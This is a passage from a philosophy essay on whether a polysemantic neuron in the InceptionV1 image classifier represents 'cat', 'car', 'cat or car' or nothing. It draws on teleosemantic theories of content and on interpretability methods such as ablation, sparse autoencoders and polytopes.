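In *Consumers Need Information* (2007), Shea objected that the theory makes some explanations empty. We want to say that the beavers' dive succeeded because the slap was true. If "true" only means that the conditions for a successful dive obtained, this is like saying that a pill sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". As Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, explains, Shea's remedy is to keep Millikan's conditions and add that the signal R must carry information about its content C:

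P(C | R) > P(C | not R)

The inequality must hold within some region of space and time, and for a common natural reason. The information must also help explain why the signaling system exists.

The inequality itself excludes very little. In the earlier example, "cat", "car" and "cat or car" all satisfy it easily. The probability of a cat is 0.347 when the neuron fires and 0.001 when it doesn't. For a car the probabilities are 0.616 and 0.004, and for "cat or car" they are 0.963 and 0.005.

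The requirement of a common natural reason could be more selective. Cats make the neuron fire because of their whiskers and fur, and cars because of their shiny fronts, so "cat or car" seems to pass the inequality for two unrelated reasons. If Shea's condition is read strictly, "cat or car" fails it, while "cat" and "car" each meet it. A defender of the disjunctive reading could reply that the neuron's wiring is a single reason for both. But then any two things that make the same neuron fire would have a common reason, and the requirement would not rule out any disjunction of them.

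Millikan replied that we can explain successful behavior by true representations without mentioning information. She also proposed a different, more local kind of information to explain how simple systems come to have true representations. Artiga also thinks the original theory can answer the charge that it is empty. For 4e:55, however, both sides need to know what later layers do with its output.

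### Dog heads and cars

Olah and colleagues call a neuron a *client* of any earlier neuron it relies on. A circle detector, for example, is a client of the curve detectors that feed into it. Clients are the obvious candidates for Millikan's consumers, and two circuits in InceptionV1 suggest how much clients can differ in what they require from the signal.

In the dog-head circuit, the left-facing and right-facing pathways run separately through three layers and inhibit each other at each step. The network then joins the two pathways in the final dog-head neurons. The regions that excite these neurons extend in different directions for the two orientations, which allows the snouts to meet at the same point.

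Either a dog's head facing left or one facing right can activate a final neuron. None of InceptionV1's labels depends on which way a dog is facing, so a client that helps to identify the breed can treat the two alike. The client succeeds if there is a dog's head, and on Millikan's theory that is what the neuron represents. The disjunction describes only how the network detects heads. Olah and colleagues do not trace the final neurons' clients, so this conclusion relies on what the labels require.

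One circuit spreads a car detector's signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing did not happen because it couldn't tell them apart. According to Olah and colleagues, a later layer can still recover the dog signal accurately as long as dogs and cars do not occur together. If they did, a strong output might come from a dog in full view or from a half-hidden dog beside a car.

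A client that identifies dog breeds needs a signal for dogs, and one that identifies types of car needs a signal for cars. None of the labels provides a reason to treat dogs and cars alike. The same is true of cats and cars, so we expect each client of 4e:55 to need a signal for one or the other, although the labels alone can't establish what each client does.

### Two consumers and a car neuron

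This contrast suggests a test. A consumer uses the neuron's signal to mean "cat or car" if it does the same thing for cats and cars and succeeds both times, but not if it succeeds only with cats and relies on other neurons to rule out cars.

To see how the test works, let A be the output of a simplified cat-and-car neuron, which is 5 for a cat, 5 for a car and 10 for a cat beside a car. Let B be the output of a second neuron, which is 5 whenever there is a car and 0 otherwise. Here are three small networks, each with two consumers:

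- In the *braking network*, one consumer applies a vehicle's brakes and the other sounds its horn. Each outputs max(0, A − 2).
- In the *unaided classifier*, one consumer supports the label "cat" and the other supports the label "car". Each also outputs max(0, A − 2).
- In the *aided classifier*, the consumers support the same two labels but also use the car neuron. The cat consumer outputs max(0, A − B) and the car consumer outputs max(0, A + B − 5).

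The last column of the table shows what happens if a researcher sets A to 5 when there is neither a cat nor a car.

| Network | Cat | Car | Cat beside car | A set to 5, nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Brakes 3, horn 3 | Brakes 3, horn 3 | Brakes 8, horn 8 | Brakes 3, horn 3 |
| Unaided classifier | Cat 3, car 3 | Cat 3, car 3 | Cat 8, car 8 | Cat 3, car 3 |
| Aided classifier | Cat 5, car 0 | Cat 0, car 5 | Cat 5, car 10 | Cat 5, car 0 |

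In the braking network, stopping is the right response to both cats and cars. Both consumers treat the signal as "cat or car", so the disjunctive reading is correct, though "obstacle" might be a better name for the content. The neuron is in error if it fires in response to a shadow.

The unaided classifier does the same arithmetic, but its consumers succeed under different conditions. Supporting "cat" helps only if there is a cat, and likewise for "car". This favors the two-content reading, with "cat" as the content for one consumer and "car" for the other. When there is only a cat, the content for the car consumer is false, and the classifier needs other evidence to avoid the wrong label. So the content depends on what the consumers are for, not just on the weights from the neuron to them.

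Shea describes signals in nature that have two uses. Fireflies use a flash to find a receptive female, and predators use the same flash to find a nutritious insect. Millikan would not count the predators' use, because fireflies did not evolve to cooperate with predators. In the worm *C. elegans*, the signal that drives the worm forward also cancels a balancing reflex that would get in the way. Shea concludes that a single vehicle can have two contents because it has two downstream uses. The unaided classifier is more like the worm than the firefly, because training shapes a neuron and its consumers together.

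### When consumers combine signals

The aided classifier is harder to interpret. Neither consumer treats cats and cars alike, so neither seems to use "cat or car" as such. But a defender of the disjunctive reading could say that the cat consumer infers that there is a cat from A's premise that there is a cat or a car and B's information that there is no car.

This description fails when a cat is beside a car. We can't infer whether there is a cat from "there is a cat or a car" and "there is a car". Yet the cat consumer correctly outputs 5, because A rises to 10 and subtracting B leaves 5. If A were instead 5 whenever at least one of the two was present, the consumer would output 0 and miss the cat.

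Replacing A with a pure cat signal would be worse. The cat consumer would still miss a cat beside a car, and the car consumer would also miss every car that appears alone, since its output would be 0 + 5 − 5 = 0. The consumers, as wired, therefore depend on A's response to cars. If B failed to respond to a car, the cat consumer would wrongly support "cat", but the fault would be in B.

The consumers use the combined strength of the cat and car signals. This total could be a third kind of content for A, but it is odd to say that a neuron represents a total of things that have nothing in common. Alternatively, the content might belong to A and B together, with outputs of 5 and 0 meaning a cat, 5 and 5 a car, and 10 and 5 both. That would support the reading on which A has no content by itself, and it raises the question of whether a single neuron is the right unit to assign content to.

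Shea gives a reason not to merge the two signals too quickly. People can judge the number of flashes they see or tones they hear, and there is evidence that one area of the brain records the number in both cases. Shea supposes, for simplicity, that a second signal records whether they were seen or heard. Merging the signals would hide how the brain performs the task, so Shea prefers to say that the shared signal represents number and the second represents the kind of thing. One could similarly give A a content of its own and let B specify which animal or vehicle is present. But number is a property that flashes and tones can share, whereas A records only how strongly cats and cars excite it.

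If cats and cars never appeared together, the cat and car consumers would each work equally well with the sum or with a strict "cat or car" signal. The same lack of overlap that lets the two features share a neuron easily would therefore make it hard to tell which signal the consumers use.

A real second neuron would also miss some cars. Suppose, in the earlier example of a million images, that it fires for 90 per cent of the cars that excite the cat-and-car neuron and for nothing else. When the cat-and-car neuron fires and the second neuron is silent, 9,000 cats, 1,600 cars and 970 other things remain, so the probability of a cat is 9,000/11,570, or about 0.78, up from 0.35 without the second neuron. A consumer that weighs evidence this way depends on how likely cats and cars each are, which "cat or car" leaves out. Shea allows for states that represent a probability distribution. On that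 view, the cat-and-car neuron's firing might mean "probably a car, possibly a cat", and its accuracy would be a matter of degree.

### Evidence from weights and ablation

Olah and colleagues already look at a neuron's clients (the later neurons that receive its output) for evidence about what it detects. The clients of curve detectors detect things that involve curves, such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and they use the curve detectors as one would expect. This is some of the best evidence that the network uses the detectors' responses to curves.

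This method is much harder to apply to polysemantic neurons. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them amounts to 25 connections that researchers can't consider separately. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a neuron that responds to kittens and trucks might be useful because cats are evidence of kittens, or because car fronts are evidence of trucks. The same weight also makes cats count as evidence of trucks, which may be only a side effect.

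Ablation does not avoid this difficulty, because setting A to 0 stops the consumers in all three small networks from responding to a lone cat or a lone car. If an ablation harmed a network's ability to recognize both cats and cars, it would show that the network uses both responses. That would meet the causal part of the definition of polysemanticity in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, but it would not show whether the neuron has one disjunctive content, two contents or none.

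Switching the neuron *on* is more informative. The table's last column shows that when nothing is present, setting A to 5 makes the unaided classifier support both labels, but the aided classifier supports only "cat" because B is inactive. If researchers switched on 4e:55 and only the cat labels rose, that would be evidence that later layers normally use other neurons to recognize cars. Neuroscientists have done both kinds of experiment on the brain's face area. Baker and colleagues report that electrically stimulating this area makes people see something like a face, and that damaging it impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities.

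*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, the 2025 study of overlapping neurons in language models, also tested a more selective kind of ablation, switching neurons off only when their outputs fell within the range typical of one concept. This interfered less with other concepts than switching the neurons off completely. A shared neuron's contribution to one concept can therefore be partly separated from its contribution to another, but the result doesn't show that later layers treat the ranges differently. If two kinds of text usually produce different outputs from a neuron, switching off one range mostly disables the neuron for one kind of text, whatever later layers do with its output.

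Other experiments test the use of larger units. Baker and colleagues describe "neural stitching", in which researchers feed one network's internal activity into the later layers of another. If performance hardly suffers, the later layers can use the other network's activity much as they use their own network's. Williams and colleagues discuss work on language models in which researchers found directions that indicated whether a statement was true. Philosophers objected that such a direction does not count as a belief unless the model uses it, and Marks and Tegmark (2024) then altered activity along these directions to test whether the model's answers changed. Both methods test use better than a correlation does because, as Baker and colleagues note, some information that researchers can extract from a brain has no effect on behavior. But they test whole layers or directions, so they do not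 show what the consumers of a single polysemantic neuron need.

Olah and colleagues report no outgoing weights or ablations for 4e:55. They planned to test their account of the dog-head circuit by editing its weights, but their article gives no results. The claim that later neurons taking input from 4e:55 separate cats from cars therefore still rests mainly on the labels.

### Too many consumers

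Millikan's examples have a few easily identified consumers, but a neuron in InceptionV1 can affect hundreds of neurons in the next block of layers. Many of the connecting weights are probably small, and some may be accidents of training. If every neuron with a nonzero weight counts as a consumer, 4e:55 might have hundreds of contents. Shea raises a similar objection about brains, where signals skip layers, run in loops and reach behavior by several routes, which makes it hard to identify the consumer in a principled way.

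The tests of training described earlier could shorten the list by counting a later neuron as a consumer only if training maintained its weight from 4e:55 because the connection reduced errors. But this might still leave many consumers that use the signal differently. For example, a later neuron that supports the label "mushroom" might have a negative weight from 4e:55. A cat and a car are equally good evidence that the photograph is not of a mushroom, so this neuron would treat them alike. There could be many such consumers, because most labels have nothing to do with either cats or cars.

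The mushroom neuron uses this signal successfully whenever there is no mushroom, whether or not there is a cat or a car. The polysemantic neuron would help it just as much by firing at a raccoon. So this only looks like the shared use that the disjunctive reading requires. By Millikan's method, the content for this consumer seems to be "no mushroom", which is as remote from what excites the polysemantic neuron as the absence of predators was from the color red.

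Frogs cannot catch food without oxygen, so Millikan's theory might seem to imply that the frog's signal also means there is enough oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers answer that only conditions specific to the signal count, and there is normally enough oxygen whether or not the signal occurs. The same reply may help with 4e:55. Most photographs contain no mushrooms whether or not it fires, so "no mushroom" is more like a background condition than a content. This removes the unwanted content but leaves the mushroom neuron with no clear content to assign, so it gives little support to "cat or car".

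### Success without action

A frog's tongue either catches food or misses it, but most of a classifier's neurons only pass signals to other neurons. If a consumer's job is to produce another representation, its success seems to depend on whether that representation is correct, so we would need to know the later content before we could work out the earlier one. Shea doubts that Millikan's approach can avoid this circularity in systems with many layers.

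InceptionV1 was trained to match its final answers to labels that people supplied. We can therefore say that a consumer of 4e:55 succeeds when its output helps the network give the right label, without first deciding what that output represents. This standard favors "cat" and "car" over "cat or car", because a network that confused cats with cars would mislabel both.

Shea's discussion of ALCOVE, a small network that sorts objects into categories, shows why such confusions matter. ALCOVE has a layer of units that respond to particular objects, between its units for visual features and its units for categories. Shea suggests finding a state's content by asking which correlation, if it were stronger, would most improve performance. This test gives no clear answer for the middle layer, because confusing two objects in the same category does no harm. Shea decides that the units represent particular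 objects because this better explains how the network sorts them. Dog heads facing left and right are like two objects in one category, since confusing them need not affect the label, whereas cats and cars belong to different categories.

Labels are an imperfect standard of success, though. If a cat is sitting on a car and the label is "tabby", training penalizes the network for supporting "car", although a car is there. The car signal would then be true but unhelpful. A defender of Millikan's theory could say that what matters is why the signal usually helps, which is that a car is present.

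The standard also depends on the task. Baker and colleagues note that a brain response to faces and electrical outlets need not mean "face or outlet" if we take its task to be recognizing people, because responding to an outlet then fails at the task. They add that engineers can give a network's internal states new roles by training it on a new task. Suppose that engineers kept InceptionV1 up to mixed4e, replaced the later layers and trained only the new ones to stop a vehicle for anything in its path. The weights leading into 4e:55 would stay the same, so the neuron would fire at the same images. But its new consumers could use the disjunction "cat or car" itself, and a firing that once caused an error in a cat consumer would now correctly stop the vehicle.

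## Whether the neuron or the whole layer carries content

In the aided classifier, the cat consumer could detect a cat only by combining the outputs of two neurons. If "cat" belongs to a pattern across many neurons, there may be no fact about what any one of them represents, and the classifier can still work well.

### Two neurons together

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, illustrate the idea with two neurons that respond to two features of the world, X and Y:

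n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

If n₁ is 3, X could be 6 and Y 0, or the reverse, or both could be 3. The second neuron is no better on its own. But together they determine both features:

X = n₁ + n₂

Y = n₁ − n₂

The sum measures the pair's activity along the direction (1, 1), and the difference measures it along (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, as in the rotated layer described earlier, so the pair can misrepresent X and still represent Y correctly. If X is how strongly a cat is present in the image and Y is how strongly a car is present, n₁ is a cat-and-car neuron.

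Hacohen and Vishne conclude that the whole population of neurons carries the content. They say that neither neuron alone tracks X or Y, because neither fixes the variable's value. That is a stricter condition than the probability-based theories set. If X and Y are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between n₁ and each of them is about 0.71. So the pair carries more information than either neuron alone, but we need another premise, perhaps about what later layers use, to conclude that a single neuron has no content.

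The example also needs a small change to fit InceptionV1. For a lone car of strength 6, n₂ would be −3, which the max step turns into 0. The pair then outputs (3, 0), the same as for a cat and a car of strength 3 each. Adding a third neuron, n₃, that outputs half of Y − X when Y is greater than X and 0 otherwise distinguishes the two cases. Then X = n₁ + n₂ − n₃ and Y = n₁ − n₂ + n₃.

With superposition, the directions overlap, and thresholds are needed to separate them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If both fire, a later car neuron receives two contributions and passes its threshold. Later neurons for the other four features receive only one each and stay silent.

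### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real layer, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them by rewriting the layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, often called a dictionary. If h is the list of the layer's outputs, the autoencoder computes

z = max(0, Eh + c)

h′ = Dz + d

Each column of D is a learned direction, and each number in z is the activation of one of them. E is a table of weights that works out these activations from h, and c and d are lists of constants. Training adjusts all four to reduce

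L = ‖h − h′‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term measures how much h′ differs from h. The second penalizes activation, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The columns of D have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the columns longer and the activations smaller. Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that z is usually much longer than h, so without the penalty the autoencoder could copy its input and learn nothing useful.

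A three-neuron layer shows why the penalty favors directions over neurons. Suppose a cat produces activity in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a car produces activity in the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), so the first neuron responds to both. The table compares the penalty, in multiples of λ, for a dictionary of the three neurons and a dictionary of the two directions.

| What is there | Layer's activity | Penalty using neurons | Penalty using directions |
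|---|---|---|---|
| Cat of strength 5 | (3, 4, 0) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 |
| Car of strength 5 | (3, 0, 4) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 |
| Both | (6, 4, 4) | 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

The neurons and the learned directions can both reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the directions do so more sparsely. The first neuron outputs 3 for either a cat alone or a car alone, while the learned directions distinguish the two.

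The penalty also distorts the activations slightly. For a cat of strength s, the value of z that minimizes the loss is s − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a cat of strength 5 is encoded as 4.8, and a cat weaker than 0.2 produces no activation.

### What the method has found

Bricken and colleagues popularized the method in 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied it to a one-layer language model. According to Grindrod, one of their dictionaries had 4,096 directions, and people could interpret many of them. A year later, Templeton and colleagues used dictionaries of up to 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. One direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers forced it to stay active, the model talked about nothing else and identified itself as the bridge. This is evidence that later layers respond to the direction. However, the activation had to be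 higher than it normally gets, and forcing activations this high often makes a model produce nonsense.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the model's early layers. The autoencoders separated some polysemantic neurons into directions that each responded to fewer kinds of thing. They also found curve detectors for angles that the known curve-detecting neurons did not cover. Researchers could not have found these detectors by examining one neuron at a time. The results do not include 4e:55, which is in a later layer, mixed4e. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work with a variant that allows only a fixed number of directions to be active at once. The relevant test for 4e:55 would be to train an autoencoder on mixed4e, list the directions that give unit 55 a large weight,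 and see whether one responds to cats and another to cars.

More recent versions use one dictionary for all of a model's layers. Grindrod describes work from 2025 that traced how a language model completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Directions for capitals and states became active, then one for Texas, and this made "Austin" a more likely answer.

Copying a layer successfully is not enough to show that the directions have content. Grindrod compares it to printing each English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting every sheet into ten columns. Many columns would match, and we could rebuild any word from a shared set of columns, but we would learn nothing about the meanings of several words from a column they share. The case for content therefore depends on what the directions respond to and what they do.

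### The raccoon returns

If an autoencoder found separate cat and car directions in mixed4e, nobody would need to decide whether either meant "cat or car". But the raccoon whose face excites the cat inputs at strength 4 produces (2.4, 3.2, 0) in the three-neuron layer, which the autoencoder rewrites as the cat direction with an activation of 4. "Cat or raccoon" fits this direction better than "cat" does, which is the original problem of the dog and the fox. Assigning content to directions instead of neurons removes the part of the problem specific to polysemantic neurons, but a theory of content still has to explain why the direction's response to the raccoon is an error.

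The autoencoder also introduces a difficulty called *feature absorption*. Suppose that a tabby excites a direction for cats in general and another for tabby markings, at right angles, each with a strength of 1. Using both directions incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single direction aimed straight at tabbies incurs √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. So a large enough dictionary will tend to include a tabby direction, and the general cat direction will then not activate when a tabby appears. Grindrod's example is a direction for women's names that responds to all of them except "Lily", because "Lily" has its own direction.

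Once the autoencoder's cat direction stops responding to tabbies, it could represent "cat" and miss every tabby, or represent "cat other than a tabby" and make no mistakes. Correlation favors the second option, much as it favored adding the fox to "dog", except that here the content shrinks to fit the exceptions. But absorption happens only in the autoencoder and doesn't change the classifier. A tabby still drives the layer partly in the direction for cats in general, and later layers can still use that. So we can't assume that a direction the autoencoder learns is one of the classifier's own vehicles.

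Favoring fewer active directions also makes combined features more likely. A small dictionary might describe colored shapes with five directions: circle, square, red, blue and green. A larger one can have six, one for each colored shape, so that only one direction needs to be active at a time instead of two. "Blue square" is not a disjunction, but the larger dictionary has no single direction for "blue", and anyone looking for it would have to combine "blue square" and "blue circle".

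The same data can also produce different dictionaries. Suppose that cats, cars and dogs appear equally often, always alone and at the same strength, and drive the layer in three directions at right angles. A dictionary with room for only two directions can't include all three, and the loss is the same whichever one it leaves out. One training run might find the directions for cats and cars, and another, starting from different random weights, those for cats and dogs. If λ is zero, a single direction halfway between "car" and "dog" copies the layer just as well as a direction for one of them, so a dictionary that is too small can produce polysemantic directions of its own.

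Leask and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no uniquely correct dictionary. They compared two autoencoders and found that the smaller one lacked directions that would have improved its performance, while some of the larger one's directions broke down into directions from the smaller one. Grindrod considers this result preliminary because it involves only two autoencoders. Newer "Matryoshka" autoencoders train nested groups of directions, and the smallest group has to copy the layer on its own, which pushes its directions to be general. This reduces both absorption and combination. However, a dictionary that contains both "cat" and "tabby" still doesn't show which one a later neuron is using.

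### Weak activations

Learned directions can also respond to a mix of things when they are only weakly active. Grindrod looked up the word "growing" in a passage from *Moby-Dick*, using the directions that Bricken and colleagues had published. Four directions were noticeably active. One, labelled "words predicting me/myself/I", was at 15 per cent of its maximum. According to a description written by a language model, its strong activations come from first-person words and words about the passage of time, but its weakest occur more or less randomly, at words such as "spent", "when" and "end".

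These descriptions rely on samples of text and can be wrong. The description of another of the four mentions physical force and effort, but Grindrod found that the strongest examples were verbs applied to parts of the body, such as "flaring" nostrils.

If the direction means "first-person word", its weak activations are mostly errors. But a model might, as Grindrod suggests, treat anything below a certain level as noise, in which case weak activations may need no content. We can check this with the tests of use described earlier, by setting the direction to a low level and seeing whether later layers respond. If they compute something like max(0, z − 2), for example, an activation of 1 has no effect, and it would be odd to call it a mistake. But if weak activations do affect the answer, a label based on the strongest examples leaves out part of what the direction does.

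### Evidence for neurons

Recent work also makes a case for going back to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), from the research group Transluce, reports that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as learned directions do. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to an answer. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behavior.

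This result weakens one argument for sparse autoencoders, that a description in terms of neurons would be hopelessly long. Neurons also have the advantage of being parts of the model, whereas an autoencoder's dictionary comes from a second, separately trained network that introduces its own errors. But the result shows only how many neurons a task needs, so all hundred could be polysemantic and contribute to unrelated tasks too. In the three-neuron layer, for example, a cat activates only two neurons, but one of them also responds to cars. To show that single neurons carry single contents, researchers would also have to show that each neuron does the same job in every task it contributes to.

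Another approach is to train a different kind of network. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few dozen connections. The researchers argue that this substantially untangles the models' computations. If so, single neurons may be good candidates for vehicles of content in these models even if they are poor ones in InceptionV1, and whether neurons carry content would depend on the network.

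### Clusters of activity

Philosophers had considered units larger than the neuron before sparse autoencoders existed. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, proposes that the vehicles of content are clusters in activation space, where each neuron supplies one coordinate and each image is a point. To find these clusters, Townsend (2023) explains in a thesis, we plot the images that a trained network classifies correctly and look for groups of points that are close together and far from the rest. The network treats a new image that lands in an existing cluster the same way as the training images there, which helps explain how it can classify images it wasn't trained on.

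In the three-neuron layer, a cat produces (3, 4, 0) and a car produces (3, 0, 4). The first neuron responds equally to both, but the points are about 5.7 apart. Other cats and cars that produce activations of similar strength will fall near these points, forming two clusters. A cluster represents the task-relevant property that its training images share and that distinguishes them from other clusters. The raccoon, at (2.4, 3.2, 0), is only 1 away from the cat and about 5.2 from the car, so it falls in the cat cluster and the network misrepresents it as a cat.

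This gives the right result for the raccoon only if the shared property is "cat" and not "cat or raccoon". All the training images in the cluster fit both descriptions. Shea excludes such disjunctions by allowing only properties that could figure in causal or constitutive explanations of what the outputs represent, and leaves the question of which properties those are to metaphysics. The clusters do not solve the disjunction problem, but they are a better starting point for solving it than a neuron that responds to cats and cars.

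Clusters handle combinations less well than directions do. A cat beside a car produces (6, 4, 4), which is 5 away from both the lone cat and the lone car, so it would presumably start a third cluster with no obvious connection to the other two. Directions handle this case easily, because the point is the sum of the points for the cat and the car. For a photograph with a cat, a car, a tree and a bicycle, a theory based on clusters might need a separate cluster for each combination of objects.

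### Regions with flat sides

Azhar (2016), whose theory Townsend also describes, divides activation space according to the network's answers. In a small network with two hidden neurons, the output might be

y = tanh(2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3)

A positive output means one class and a negative output the other, so the line 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 = 0 cuts the space in two. With more neurons and outputs, the cuts produce regions with flat sides, called polytopes. Azhar treats these as the vehicles, and identifies the content of a region Q with the class C that contributes most to the mutual information between classes and regions:

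P(C and Q) log₂ [P(C and Q) / (P(C) P(Q))]

Suppose a network sees five triangles and five circles, and all the triangles and one circle land in region Q. The score for "triangle" is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3), or about 0.37, and the score for "circle" is about −0.16, so the region means "triangle" and the circle in Q is an error.

However, the method gives this result only because the candidates are the classes that the network's designers chose. If we also allow "triangle or that particular circle", its score is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.36), or about 0.44, which is higher than the score for "triangle". As with the correlation coefficient, the measure doesn't give a high score to every disjunction, since "triangle or circle" scores 0, but it does to the one that would count the mistake as a success.

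Black and colleagues use the term "polytope" for much smaller regions. Each neuron in a network like InceptionV1 is either on or off, and a polytope is a set of activity patterns that turn the same later neurons on and off. Within a polytope, no later neuron crosses its threshold, so the rest of the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers. The researchers grouped nearby activity patterns in InceptionV1 and in GPT-2, and most of the groups were monosemantic. Some in InceptionV1 contained a single type of animal. Black and colleagues predict that the different meanings of a polysemantic neuron correspond to different regions in which it is active. For 4e:55, that would mean one group of regions for cats and another for cars.

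They also measured how many boundaries lie between pairs of images, relative to the distance between their activity patterns. In the trained network, boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the gap grew in later layers. An untrained network showed no such pattern. This suggests that training places boundaries where the network has to treat images differently.

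In a further experiment, the researchers multiplied a layer's activity by a constant, which changes its strength but not its direction. At some strengths, the network's answer changed, for example from "cougar" to "cheetah". A direction may therefore keep its meaning only within a certain range of strengths. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, many of these changes happened where boundaries were sparse. They also found directions in both networks that kept roughly the same meaning across many regions, and they are unsure whether polytopes are worth the extra complexity. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and no one has yet found a way to break a polytope description into features that people can understand one at a time.

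### Overlapping vehicles

Clusters, regions and directions all extend across a layer. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston uses an experiment on monkeys by Mante and colleagues (2013) to argue against the idea that a system can be divided into parts that each carry their own content.

The monkeys watched a field of moving red and green dots. On some trials they had to report which way most of the dots were moving, and on others which color was more common, by looking to one side or the other. The researchers recorded from cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions. Most cells responded to a mixture of motion, color, the current task and the choice. In the combined activity of the population, however, motion and color each had their own direction, roughly at right angles to each other. Both kinds of information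 were present on every trial, but only the relevant kind moved the activity towards a choice.

Shea (2018) describes this system as having one vehicle for the task and another, with two dimensions, for motion and color. Burnston considers the division arbitrary because we could equally count three vehicles, or one with three dimensions, and none of these options corresponds to a separate group of cells. Hacohen and Vishne, discussing the same experiment, count a single vehicle with several contents.

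Burnston still thinks vehicles are real, but allows them to overlap completely. On this view, a system has distinct vehicles for two contents if changes in each affect the system's behavior in distinct ways that help it perform its task. In the three-neuron layer, a cat and a car change the activity in different ways, and a classifier can use the difference to choose the right label. The layer therefore has one vehicle for "cat" and another for "car", and the first neuron belongs to both.

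Taken alone, the first neuron fails this condition. A cat and a car each raise its output by 3, so a later neuron that received only this output would respond the same way to both. The first neuron therefore can't carry "cat" and "car" as separate contents. It could still carry the single content "cat or car" if a common response to cats and cars helped with the task, as it did in the braking network.

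### Finding the same vehicle again

A common view is that a unit is a real vehicle in the network, and not just convenient for researchers, if it turns up repeatedly, on different occasions, with different tools and in different brains. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, objects that this depends on what counts as the same pattern. A sequence of spikes from a brain cell might match an earlier one in average rate but not in exact timing. Neuroscientists deal with this by ignoring some differences, for example by averaging over cells or over time. Mace thinks this is good scientific practice but doesn't prove that the brain uses the averaged pattern, since averaging might lump together several real vehicles or leave out details that matter.

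Some of these difficulties disappear in artificial networks, because researchers can record every output exactly and the same photograph always produces the same activity. But if engineers retrained InceptionV1 from different random weights, they would have no reason to expect unit 55 of mixed4e to respond to cats and cars again. Shea requires that networks trained on the same task be able to share a vehicle, which counts against identifying a vehicle by its position in the layer. Clusters meet this requirement, because two networks can group the same images together even if they have different numbers of neurons.

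There is evidence that whole arrangements of activity recur too. Townsend trained networks of various sizes to classify colors by hue, saturation or lightness, using measurements of reflected light. Networks with the same task arranged their patterns of activity similarly, even if they had learned from different data, and the arrangements matched independent descriptions of how colors are related. Townsend takes this to support a theory that the whole set of patterns represents its subject by resembling it, as a map does by placing dots closer together for cities that are closer together.

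Sparse autoencoders also face a difficulty that Mace raises about tools in general. To check that a tool finds real vehicles of content, we seem to need to know already which vehicles are real. Researchers often judge an autoencoder's dictionary by how easily people can interpret its directions. This favors directions that match concepts people already have, so a dictionary whose directions are easy to label is weaker evidence about the network than it seems.

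### Meaning from position

If the whole arrangement carries the content, single directions, like single neurons, may not carry content on their own. Grindrod defends a view of this kind for language models called *holism*, on which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Language models store words as points in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. Learned directions could undermine this picture if they supplied basic meanings from which the model builds the rest, but most are too specific to be basic. Examples from one model include references to roofs, sports injuries and video compression standards. Grindrod therefore treats the directions as further items in the same space, with meanings that depend on which other items are nearby.

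This view relies on a limited number of items, although the space is continuous. There is a direction halfway between those for salt and air conditioning, and Grindrod argues that we shouldn't expect it to mean anything. The cat-and-car neuron, the first in the three-neuron layer, has the direction (1, 0, 0). This is about 53 degrees from both the cat and car directions, but only 43 degrees from the direction halfway between them, so Grindrod's argument supports the no-content reading of the neuron.

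But closeness alone doesn't give the cat direction a correctness condition. If the cat direction is close to the directions for dogs and foxes and far from those for trucks, a direction that meant "cat or raccoon" would be too. Grindrod notes that some critics think representations that depend only on relations among words lack a proper connection to the world. An image classifier has more of a connection, because photographs of cats activate its directions. But to use that connection to decide what a direction represents, we need to know which photographs activate it by mistake.

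## Arguments for one disjunctive content, two contents or none

On Burnston's view, a whole layer can carry "cat" and "car" separately, but a single neuron that gives the same output for both is a harder case. It is unclear whether one state can have two contents, at least if its contents are objective facts about it. Hacohen and Vishne argue that one state can't. They write about brains, mainly about populations of cells, though they think a case can be made that single cells have several contents too. Applying their argument to 4e:55 extends it.

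### One state, one content

The argument starts from the claim that to represent X is to represent only X. Hacohen and Vishne compare this to marriage in a country that forbids bigamy, where being married to X rules out being married to Y, whereas being friends with X doesn't rule out having other friends. They think representation is exclusive in the same way as marriage because of how it allows for error. If a cell's rapid firing represents red, then the same firing in response to anything that isn't red is a misrepresentation.

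Disjunctive contents obey this rule. Suppose a state means "red or moving left". If a green thing is moving left, that state is correct, but a state that meant "red" would be incorrect. Their correctness conditions differ, so a state that means "red or moving left" does not also mean "red", even though anything red also has the property of being red or moving left. Likewise, if 4e:55 means "cat or car", it does not also mean "cat", so the disjunctive reading and the two-content reading can't both be right.

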